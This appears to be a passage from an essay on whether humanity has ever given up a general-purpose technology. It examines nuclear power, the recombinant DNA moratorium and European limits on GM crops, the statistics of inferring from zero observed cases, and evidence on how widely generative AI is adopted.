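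Feldman and Yoon (2012), in *An empirical test for general purpose technology*, compared patents associated with the Cohen–Boyer method with a control group of similar origin, testing for complementarity with other technologies, breadth of application, and discontinuity with earlier technology. Their results suggest that researchers can use patent data to identify the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. *The spatial diffusion and adoption of rDNA methods* also uses patents to trace the method's spread from the San Francisco area into other industries and regions of the United States.

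Patents are an awkward measure of generality, since Moser and Nicholas's test made electricity look less general than chemistry. Feldman and Yoon's comparison shows that recombinant DNA stood out from similar inventions, but it doesn't show that most of the economy uses it. Bekar and colleagues accept such studies as minimum estimates of how many later inventions a technology made possible. On that reading, Feldman and Yoon's result supports calling genetic engineering general-purpose, but some economists would still exclude it because its uses are concentrated in a few sectors.

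### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". *The axis of US decline*, from Faster, Please!, mentions the commission's 1960s plan to build a thousand nuclear plants by 2000. The country has never had more than 112 reactors running at once. Utilities ordered about 250 and cancelled nearly half, including every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978. They then placed no orders for about 30 years.

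Ruttan recalls that people expected the oil crisis of the early 1970s to increase demand for nuclear power, but that concerns about safety, health and the environment stopped its expansion by the end of the decade. Other researchers blame slower growth in demand, cost overruns, regulation, public opposition or some combination of these.

American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until 1973, then by roughly 2.5% a year over the next two decades. At the old rate it would have almost quadrupled in those 20 years, but it grew by only about two-thirds. A reactor could take ten years to build, so utilities had ordered many of them in advance to meet demand that never came. They cancelled dozens of coal plants as well as reactors, and nuclear regulation cannot explain the coal cancellations.

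In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office compared the estimated and actual costs of 75 nuclear reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977. On average, the reactors cost three times the estimate, excluding interest. Those begun in 1966 and 1967, before the strictest rules took effect, cost about twice as much as planned.

AI Impacts gives regulation the most weight. It reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. Rule changes during construction were especially damaging because builders had to redo finished work. Delay also adds interest. Suppose a utility spends 100 evenly over the construction of a reactor, all of it borrowed at 10% a year. With interest, the reactor costs about 128 if it takes five years to build and 187 if it takes 12.

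Protesters stopped a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964, and later opponents built national organisations. These never won a national ban, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But they challenged individual projects and pressed for stricter rules, so some of the effect of opposition came through regulation or delay.

Researchers disagree most about how much of the rise in nuclear plant costs to attribute to regulation. In a summary of its case studies, AI Impacts says that safety oversight made American plants ten times more expensive, which attributes nearly all of the increase to regulation. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the costs item by item and found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as engineering and the supervision of workers. The cost of the building that encloses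 the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules caused only part of that. But rules can also raise indirect costs by requiring documentation and inspections, so these findings do not settle how much of the increase regulation caused.

Slow growth in electricity demand probably explains many of the reactor cancellations of the 1970s, but it does not explain why utilities built gas and coal plants instead over the next 30 years, when demand was still growing. High costs explain that better, and regulation clearly contributed to them. Researchers have not agreed on how much each factor contributed.

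Some economists date the collapse to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, find that the number of plants grew much more slowly after the disaster, especially in democracies. In the United States, campaign donations from fossil fuel interests rose after the accident and became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power in Congress. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, a related working paper, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies and finds that it was greater in countries with large fossil fuel reserves.

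Reactor orders suggest that nuclear construction in the United States was already ending before Chernobyl, although Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) concludes from this research that the accident ended it. Reactors were still opening in the late 1980s because utilities were finishing those they had ordered in the 1960s and 1970s, and openings would have dried up soon afterwards even without an accident. Chernobyl may have made a recovery less likely.

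The slowdown may also have kept nuclear construction from getting cheaper. According to AI Impacts, costs fell until about 1970 by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. If that fraction were 20%, three more doublings would have cut the cost by about half, but utilities stopped building before they could find out whether the trend would continue.

### Italy, Germany and France

Voters and politicians in Italy and Germany rejected nuclear power much more explicitly. Italy held a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80% of the vote on each of its three technical questions. By 1990 Italy had closed all four of its plants. A government elected in 2008 planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Austrians had voted by a narrow majority in 1978 against switching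 on a completed plant.

In Germany, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided around 2000 to close every reactor by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the newer ones into the 2030s, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident. Before the accident, Germany's 17 reactors had supplied roughly a quarter of its electricity. Eight of them closed for good in 2011, and the last three closed in April 2023.

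France made the opposite choice. It had little oil, and in 1974 the government responded to the oil crisis by announcing, without a debate in parliament, a plan to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. The state utility, EDF, ordered similar reactors in large batches and opened more than 50 of them between 1977 and 1999. Nuclear plants now produce about 70% of French electricity. France had large protests too, but the one ministry and one utility that controlled the programme could ignore them.

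The French example shows that a rich democracy could have built far more reactors than the United States did with much the same technology, but it doesn't show that they would have stayed cheap. EDF began building its next reactor, at Flamanville in Normandy, in 2007 and connected it to the grid 12 years late, at about four times the original budget.

### What did refusing nuclear power cost?

AI Impacts estimates what the United States loses each year through rules that make new reactors too expensive:

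1. The country uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Suppose 20% of that, or 800, came from new nuclear plants instead of coal.
2. In South Korea, reactors cost a quarter as much to build. If construction makes up 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, and Americans pay $150 per megawatt-hour for it, Korean building costs would bring the price down to $60.
3. Combining this with a more optimistic estimate, AI Impacts assumes that nuclear electricity could be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. That saves $16 billion a year.
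4. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power 0.03. The switch would save about 20,000 lives a year.
5. It would also avoid about $30 billion a year in climate damage.

If the new reactors replaced natural gas, the direct saving would be close to zero, but they would still prevent about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of climate damage. Gas is the more realistic comparison today, because American utilities have already replaced more than half of their coal power, mainly with gas and wind.

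The figure of 20,000 lives also looks too high for modern coal plants. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a National Research Council study which found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants would have caused thousands of extra deaths in 2005. The reactors produced nearly 800 terawatt-hours that year. Coal plants have since become much cleaner. In 2023 Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated that pollution from American coal plants killed more than 43,000 older people a year between 1999 and 2007, but only about 1,600 in 2020. The loss of life was therefore probably greatest in the decades just after utilities stopped ordering reactors. For all the countries that resisted nuclear power, AI Impacts's overview of cases gives a lower range, of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

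Economists know more about Germany, because its reactors closed suddenly and for political reasons. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on power plants to model what each would have produced if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. The peer-reviewed study puts the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. AI Impacts, citing the same research, puts the deaths at 1,100 a year. According to emLab's *Out of phase*, the effects lasted through 2019 and remain after allowing for faster investment in renewable energy.

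The range is wide and depends on how the economists value a life. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) put the cost at $12 billion a year. German coal plants' output stayed roughly constant from 2010 to 2017 while renewable capacity doubled, so the cost comes from coal that Germany could otherwise have stopped burning. In a 2015 survey, 81% of residents supported the closures. Germans were not obviously misled about what they had chosen, but Jarvis and colleagues argue that the closures would be worth the cost only to somebody who greatly overestimated the danger of an accident.

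Two larger estimates deserve less confidence. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, attributes about 24,000 premature deaths to the German closures by March 2026. That is about 1,600 a year, not far from the academic figure, but the report has not been peer reviewed. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports a calculation by Makarin and colleagues that Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer nuclear plants and that democracies lost 318 million years of life as a result. The calculation extends the construction trend from before 1986, although American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors by then.

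### Does it matter that nuclear power had substitutes?

Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear energy was easy to restrict because other fuels could replace it, and most of this history fits that explanation. Americans burned gas, Germans burned coal, and Italians imported electricity from France, much of it nuclear. They paid more or breathed dirtier air, but they still had electricity.

But the reply does not explain why France embraced nuclear power and Italy rejected it, when both lacked fuel of their own. Substitutes made it practical to refuse nuclear power, but voters and governments still had to choose to do so. The reply also describes nuclear power as it turned out. Utilities stopped building reactors while the technology was young, and cheaper reactors might have found uses for which coal was no substitute, such as supplying heat to factories or fresh water to dry regions. This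 is speculation, but because of that possibility, the substitutes available in 1980 don't prove that nuclear power could never have become general-purpose.

Government policy has since moved back in favour of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered American regulators to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Belgium repealed its phase-out law the same month, and Italy's government later approved a bill to allow new reactors. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) lists technology firms, which want electricity for data centres, among the main backers of the American revival. It warns that opposition could return if the towns that host the plants take the risks and gain little.

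Construction has changed less than policy. At the start of 2026, more than 60 reactors were being built worldwide, about half of them in China. The only large reactors both started and finished in the United States since 1978 are two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024 after long delays. Germany's reactors remain closed, and Taiwan shut its last one in May 2025.

Nuclear power has not been forgone, since the world produces about as much of it as ever. But its share of the world's electricity has fallen by about half since the mid-1990s. Italy is the clearest case of a lasting slowdown, because voters chose it and the country has had no operating nuclear plants for more than 35 years. The United States started building no new reactors between 1978 and 2013, a gap about as long, but only part of it came from deliberate restriction.

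### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice, into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human intestine. Other biologists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* describes how Berg dropped that part of his research because he could not rule out an outbreak of cancer. His decision did little to slow the field, because Cohen and Boyer soon introduced a simpler method that many more laboratories could use. In *Another Asilomar?*, Russo recalls the fear that this method would let people create hazardous organisms.

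In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not have in nature;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

The letter urged caution about using other animal DNA in bacteria but did not ask anyone to stop the rest of the research. It had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, biologists complied.

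About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the moratorium, which had lasted about seven months. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The participants wanted to keep postponing a few of the most dangerous experiments, such as those with genes from highly infectious organisms.

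The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security and prohibited several kinds of experiment. Researchers who took the agency's money had to follow them, while companies could do so voluntarily. Some places were stricter. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months before allowing them.

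The agency relaxed the guidelines substantially within three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Nobody had fallen ill from altered bacteria, and tests had shown that the standard laboratory strain of E. coli survived poorly in the human gut. Researchers also wanted to catch up with competitors. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make insulin took its experiments to a high-security laboratory in England because the rules kept it from doing them at home. The company Genentech worked with artificially made genes, which faced fewer restrictions, and produced human insulin in bacteria that year. American regulators approved it for patients in 1982.

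The guidelines may have delayed some research by a few years, but they hardly affected how far the technology eventually spread. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists in many countries can stop part of a future general-purpose technology for several months. Conditions were unusually favourable because the request was narrow and the few dozen laboratories that could do the work depended heavily on public money. Nobody was losing sales, since Genentech was not founded until 1976. Berg and his colleagues also intended the research to resume, so the episode is weak evidence of whether they could have stopped it permanently.

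### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European restrictions on genetically modified crops have lasted much longer. American farmers began planting the crops on a large scale in 1996. The European Union approved an insect-resistant maize called MON 810 in 1998, but a group of member governments then blocked new approvals until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules.

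The ruling had little effect on what European farmers grow. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban the growing of a modified crop without showing that it is unsafe, and 17 of the 28 members at the time promptly did so across all or most of their territory. MON 810 is still the only modified crop that farmers grow commercially in the EU, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. It covers less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 200 million hectares of modified crops worldwide.

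Europeans gave up less than these figures suggest. Their farmers can grow ordinary maize, and the pest that MON 810 resists is a serious problem only in some regions. The Union refuses to grow modified crops but imports about 30 million tonnes of soya products a year for animal feed, most of them from modified plants. European patients also use medicines from modified bacteria, with little controversy.

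The restrictions did affect people elsewhere. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, citing the lack of acceptance in Europe. Some African governments hesitated to allow modified crops partly because they feared losing European customers. But farmers in the Americas kept planting them, and seed companies kept developing new ones for that market. The restrictions have slowed the technology in Europe for 28 years but have had a much smaller effect on its progress worldwide.

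Gene editing, a newer method, has put the policy under pressure. It can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding anything from another species. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that edited crops fell under the same law as older genetically modified crops, and in 2023 the European Commission proposed to exempt many of them. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments reached a deal in December 2025. Under the deal, plants with no more than 20 changes, all of kinds that conventional breeding could produce, would be exempt from most of the rules, although their seeds would carry a label. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides would not qualify.

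The deal still needed formal adoption in 2026, and the new rules would apply only two years after entering into force. Until then, the older law covers edited crops. European farmers could therefore start growing them under the lighter rules in 2028 at the earliest, 30 years after governments began blocking approvals. The restrictions on crops with genes from other species would not change.

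## Is the claim true by definition, and how much does a count of zero show?

Economists would probably list nuclear power as a general-purpose technology, alongside electricity, if it had been used to drive trains and heat factories. It never spread that far, partly because governments and voters restricted it, so it is missing from most lists. It therefore cannot count as an exception to the claim that nobody has ever forgone one.

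The same would happen to any technology that people gave up early:

1. A technology counts as general-purpose only if most of an economy uses it.
2. If people forgo a technology before it spreads, most of an economy never uses it.
3. So a technology that people forgo before it spreads never counts as general-purpose.

That conclusion follows from the definition, so no historical discovery could overturn it. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) make a similar remark about the class itself in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, a study of what older technologies imply for 5G mobile networks. They call generality of purpose "essentially tautological, given the name".

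People could give up electricity tomorrow, and it would still have been a general-purpose technology until then. So the claim that nobody has abandoned an established general-purpose technology is not true by definition, and the historical record supports it. The claim that nobody has stopped a young technology that would have become general-purpose is not true by definition either, but we cannot test it with a list of general-purpose technologies, because every technology on the list spread.

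### How far a technical definition helps

Bekar and colleagues define general-purpose technologies by their technical characteristics rather than their economic effects, so a technology can still qualify even if restrictions kept it from causing an upheaval. But their short definition also requires that a technology "is widely used across most of the economy", which excludes any that people stopped early.

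Their requirement that a technology have no close substitutes can exclude more cases. People who give up a technology usually turn to something else, so a historian can say that the technology had a close substitute and never qualified. Cave and colleagues drop this requirement because they think almost every general-purpose technology has substitutes of some kind. Even electricity competed hard with gas for household customers in the 1930s. They instead require room to improve, a wide variety of uses and several kinds of complementarity with other technologies and inputs. A historian could judge some of these from prototypes and plans, so a technology that never spread could more easily qualify.

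Bekar and colleagues also say that a technology's potential to become general-purpose depends on its internal nature, its interaction with other technologies, and how efficiently it does its job. Hydrogen fuel cells, which make electricity by combining hydrogen with oxygen, failed to become general-purpose because they were not efficient enough. Some economic models allow for such failures. In one, a candidate fails if nobody develops enough supporting components, and in another it fails if industries do not expect it to be efficient enough to adopt.

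Fuel cells failed despite a great deal of support. In 2003, President George W. Bush proposed spending $1.2 billion on hydrogen research, and Toyota has sold a fuel-cell car since 2014. If people had refused the technology, we would expect to find that governments had banned it or withdrawn support for reasons other than its performance.

It can still be hard to tell whether a technology failed or people refused it, because technologies improve with use. If governments had banned fuel cells from vehicles in 1990, engineers would have had less reason to improve them, and a historian today might conclude that fuel cells had never been viable. Cave and colleagues note that a candidate can also lose the market to an inferior rival. To classify a case, a historian would need to know how much people had spent on the technology and how fast it was improving when they stopped.

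### Missing records and mistaken refusals

Counts of forgone technologies may be too low because of survivorship bias, the error of judging only from the cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. Maas argues in a Verfassungsblog essay that people remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms control, while proposals that nobody built are little known. He adds that historians can mistake a refusal for a technical judgement, assuming that a government dropped a technology because it would not have worked, and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it.

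The Antikythera mechanism, a 32-gear model of the motions of the sun and moon, shows how little evidence even a working technology can leave. Sponge divers found it in 1901 in a Greek shipwreck from about 80 BC, and scholars largely ignored it for almost 60 years. In *Cryonics and Technological Inevitability*, Mike Darwin infers from its precision that the technology was already mature and must have had other uses, but hardly any other trace of it survives. He also argues that the Romans had the materials for hot-air balloons, and that Archimedes could have built a phonograph from wax, a needle and a thin diaphragm.

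Darwin may be too optimistic about Roman balloons, since sailcloth is heavy and leaks air. But even if he is right, we know of nobody in antiquity who refused a balloon or a phonograph, apparently because nobody thought of them. Oversights and technical failures can go unrecorded just as refusals can, so we cannot tell how many refusals to add to the count.

Lists of restraint can also be too long, because they may include technologies that would have failed anyway. One commenter objected to Maas's account of early electric cars on these grounds, blaming weak batteries rather than buyers' ideas of masculinity. The commenter noted that batteries stored about five times as much energy for their size or weight in 2020 as in 1990. Another reader replied that culture and technology were hard to separate, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made short trips and needed no hand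 crank. More demand might also have paid for better batteries, but the fivefold gain came when phone and laptop makers were paying for research with modern chemistry, so it is little evidence of what carmakers could have achieved in 1910.

A clearer example of the same mistake is Darwin's suggestion that laptops would now run on nuclear batteries if people could be trusted with them. Plutonium-238, the usual fuel for small nuclear batteries, gives off a little over half a watt of heat per gram, and such batteries typically turn about 5% of that heat into electricity. A laptop that draws 30 watts would need roughly a kilogram of plutonium. Cost and scarcity would have ruled that out even if everyone could be trusted with it.

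*The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004), a political science paper, offers a rule that helps with both errors. Researchers studying why something happened in some places and not in others should include a case where it did not happen only if it could have. By this rule, a technology that survived is evidence against forgoing only if somebody could have stopped it. Several of the 24 general-purpose technologies on the list fail that condition. For example, nobody in 8000 BC could have decided for the whole world whether to domesticate plants. Similarly, an unused technology is evidence of forgoing only if it could have succeeded.

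### What would zero out of 24 show?

Suppose that all 24 technologies on the long list were nevertheless fair tests, and that the world gave up none of them. If each had the same chance p of being forgone, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of seeing none forgone would be (1 − p)²⁴. The larger p is, the more surprising a count of zero becomes. Statisticians often take as an upper bound the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula for n tests:

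upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 24 tests the bound is about 12%. Doctors often use the simpler approximation 3/n, but Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it only for more than 30 cases (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). With three cases it would give a useless bound of 100%.

The upper bound is the highest chance that fits the evidence reasonably well, and the most likely value may be much lower. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen next time. If it has happened k times in n tests, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With zero in 24, the estimate is 1/26, or about 4%.

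| Number of independent tests, none forgone | 95% upper bound | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12% | 4% |
| 6 | 39% | 13% |
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 1 | 95% | 33% |

Laplace's rule assumes that every value of p is equally likely before we see any evidence. That gives even odds that p is above 50%, which few people would believe about forgoing a technology. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that when an event has never happened, the answer depends heavily on such starting assumptions, especially if there are few cases. It recommends basing them on whatever is already known.

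Suppose one person starts out as if they had seen one technology forgone out of five, and another as if they had seen one out of 100. If none is forgone in three tests, the first person's estimate falls from 20% to 12.5%, and the second's falls from 1% to just under 1%. After 24 such tests, the estimates are 3.4% and 0.8%. Someone who already thinks forgoing is very rare therefore learns almost nothing from the count. Laplace illustrated his rule with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, and added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident than the rule implies. Knowing why people kept past technologies would likewise be more informative than counting them.

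Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating an upper bound as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for certain genetic disorders in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The upper bound for the test's false-alarm rate implied a 1.8% chance that she had a disorder, while the best estimate implied 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious figure understated the danger. Similarly, 12% may be a cautious figure for somebody who doubts that technology is unstoppable, but it would be reckless for somebody relying on the world to refuse a dangerous invention.

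### How many tests were there?

The 24 technologies provide no tests of early refusal. If only technologies that spread can join the list, it will contain no early refusals whether p is 1% or 90%. The calculation can apply only to technologies that people might have abandoned after they became general-purpose.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking, when a study reports no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. It also matters what share of cases the data cover. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where no resident reports a burglary, which is much better evidence of a low burglary rate if 99% of residents replied than if only 10% did. Historians know about nearly every technology that most of an economy came to use, but we don't know what share of the dropped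 candidates they know about.

The 24 technologies were not independent either. Bekar and colleagues point out that electricity helped make the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible. A society that had built its economy around electricity and computers was already likely to accept the internet. If the 24 formed six groups, and people always kept or rejected each group as a whole, there would be only six independent tests and the upper bound would be 39%.

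The number shrinks further if a test requires serious opposition. If opponents had seriously tried to stop only three of the technologies worldwide, and failed each time, the upper bound on their chance of success would be 63%. Even three may be too many, because opponents fought steam carriages, railways and cars in one country or region at a time. Berg's letter of 1974 asked biologists everywhere to hold back, but only temporarily and only from two kinds of experiment. If nobody has ever tried to make the whole world give up a general-purpose technology, the record sets no limit on the chance that such an attempt would succeed.

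The rarity of such attempts is still informative. If opponents mounted a worldwide effort against one technology in eight (three out of 24), and each effort had a 63% chance of success, the world would forgo only about 8% of these technologies. A low estimate is therefore reasonable for the next technology if nothing else is known about it. If it already faces organised opposition in many countries, the 63% bound is more relevant, and it leaves the question almost entirely open.

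### A version of the claim that could be false

Bekar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Karl Popper to explain which claims evidence can disprove. Failing to find an angel can disprove the claim that there is a visible angel in this room, but not the claim that angels exist. Similarly, nobody can search all of history to prove that no general-purpose technology has ever been forgone. To test the claim, researchers would have to search a limited set of technologies, chosen without regard to what happened to them.

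They could choose the set by expected uses. The claim would then be that, among technologies that informed people expected most of an economy to use, and that engineers could have made good enough to spread, the world has never forgone one. A study to test it would need:

- several starting dates, such as 1900, 1930 and 1955, with a list for each drawn only from patents, trade journals, government reports and forecasts of the time;
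- a minimum number of industries in which people expected to use the technology, and evidence that it worked at least as a prototype;
- the same follow-up period for every technology, perhaps 50 years;
- written rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a technology spread, failed on efficiency, lost to a rival or was forgone;
- a record of who opposed each technology, in which countries and how seriously;
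- at least two researchers who classify each case separately and publish their disagreements.

Nuclear energy would be on the list for 1955, and its uses had such different outcomes that researchers should follow each one separately. Darwin recalls that the Santa Fe Railroad expected reactor-powered trains within 20 years, but no railway ever ran them. In the 1970s Medtronic sold a plutonium-powered pacemaker that could run for decades, but lithium batteries soon displaced it. The Soviet Union installed more than a thousand small nuclear generators, many in remote lighthouses. Power stations would probably count as deliberately slowed but not forgone.

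Early lists would miss some technologies. Bekar and colleagues say that people were surprised when the computer and the internet became general-purpose, and Cave and colleagues observe that such technologies often look narrow and specialised at first. If people had refused one at that stage, nobody would have recorded its potential uses, and it would be missing even from this study.

Finding enough cases would be harder still. By the formula for the upper bound, getting the bound below 10% would take 29 independent technologies that faced serious worldwide opposition and survived it. Getting it below 5% would take 59. There have almost certainly not been that many, so the study could never show that forgoing is nearly impossible. It could more easily refute the claim, since that would take only one well-documented case of a technology being forgone.

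## Does advanced AI belong to this class?

The record of past technologies is a guide to AI only if AI resembles them. Most of the recent evidence on whether it does concerns generative AI, models that produce text, code, images or other material on request. That evidence is strong enough to call generative AI a general-purpose technology, or something close to one. But when people ask whether humanity could refuse advanced AI, they usually mean much more capable systems, which nobody has built yet.

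Earlier studies mostly concerned machine learning, in which computers find patterns in data. Patent counts varied widely with the method used, as four common ways of identifying AI patents put them at between 3% and 17% of American patents in 2019. In 2023 Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis compared emerging technologies using online job advertisements. They found that machine learning and related data skills were relatively likely to be general-purpose.

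### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask which of three older inventions generative AI resembles. One of these, the light bulb, made workplaces brighter and safer, which raised output per hour as it spread. Once every workplace had light bulbs, output per hour stayed higher, but they no longer added to its growth. If they had raised it by 10% over 20 years, for example, they would have added about half a percentage point a year to growth until the end of that period.

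The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, led to other inventions, such as new factory layouts, and kept improving, so one round of gains followed another. The microscope made research more productive. Economists call such a tool an "invention of a method of invention", and a technology can be both this and general-purpose.

Baily and colleagues judge whether generative AI resembles the dynamo by three criteria close to those of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg: wide adoption, continuing improvement and further inventions. They think the case is clearest for improvement and hardest to make for adoption. In 2025 they found "substantial evidence" that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. In a peer-reviewed update, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), they call the evidence only "suggestive". They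 express more confidence again in a short version, *Generative AI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026). The same four economists wrote all three, which therefore amount to one assessment.

### How many firms and workers use AI?

The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American firms every two weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that 22% of firms were using AI at the end of July 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share at 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October, up from 17.3% the previous November. The share in health care, which has generally been slow to adopt information technology, was 27.6%.

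Older Census figures are not comparable with newer ones because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI use in any business function, as Willison (2026) shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The mid-2025 adoption figure of about 9% counted only firms that used AI to produce goods or services. Willison also finds that in recent surveys an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

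Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Baily and colleagues cite polls by McKinsey and Gallup, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | Representative sample of US firms | 24.6% of firms use AI |
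| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% of firms use AI |
| McKinsey, November 2025 | Mostly large corporations | 88% of firms use AI |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 former participants in its US small-business programme | 86% of firms use AI |
| Gallup, late 2025 | US workers | 50% have used AI at work, 13% use it daily |

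Much of the gap comes from who answered. Nearly all the firms in the Census sample are small, while McKinsey's respondents are mainly large ones. Business owners who signed up for a Goldman Sachs course may be keener on new tools than most owners. Large firms employ roughly half of American workers, so a count of firms understates how much of the economy uses AI.

Most of this use is still shallow. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed spent an average of 1.5 hours a week using AI. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years, but the executives expected it, on average, to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Only 15% of the Goldman Sachs group had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

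Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower in American factories almost two decades after Edison opened his Pearl Street station. AI has reached a quarter of firms much sooner after ChatGPT's release. But a firm counts as an AI user even if its staff only occasionally ask a chatbot for help, whereas the horsepower figure measures how much of the work motors did. So although AI has spread widely, it may not yet do a larger share of the work than electricity did in 1900.

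### Improvement and further inventions

A technology raises productivity only if people can do more with the same inputs, so Baily and colleagues don't count it as progress when a company gets a better model just by spending more on computation. Two trends meet this standard. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a comparable model about every eight months through 2024. Better chips cut the cost of a unit of computing power from $1,163 on an Nvidia graphics processor in 2007 to $20 on one sold in 2024.

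In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, published *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025), which concludes that generative AI has "considerable potential to qualify". As evidence of improvement, the paper notes that the computation used to train AI models grew 4.4-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to a trade-press account, PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*. By Baily and colleagues' standard, that is a larger input rather than progress. The paper also cites an international school test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 85% of the reading questions correctly, but only 40% of the mathematics questions. Later models have scored far higher.

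The OECD researchers assessed innovational complementarity by tracing citations between patents. More than 80% of the generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 were cited by a later patent within three years. Those published in 2018 received citations from 34 fields of technology, including medical equipment, telecommunications and transport. The researchers also looked for loops, in which inventors in another field build on a generative AI patent and AI inventors later build on that work. The number of loops grew between 2010 and 2022. These loops are close to what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had in mind, because progress passes in both directions between AI and the other field.

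Patents are still an indirect measure. The 80% figure would be more informative alongside the rate for similar non-AI patents. Generative AI patents are also concentrated in software, which had 32,780 between 2000 and 2023, more than five times as many as the life and medical sciences. A citation test once made electricity look less general than chemistry, so these tests can overstate or understate how general a technology is.

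Baily and colleagues look at products instead, and count ChatGPT as a further invention because it let people who could not program use OpenAI's models. Others include coding assistants, software that lets robots use AI models, and agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. But AI and software companies made most of these. It is harder to find ordinary firms that have reorganised themselves around AI as factories did around the electric motor. In 2024 Bresnahan observed that companies had mostly adopted earlier forms of AI where doing so required little further invention, such as at firms that had been digital from the start.

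### An ordinary general-purpose technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal. They think AI will follow the usual pattern and transform the economy, but over decades.

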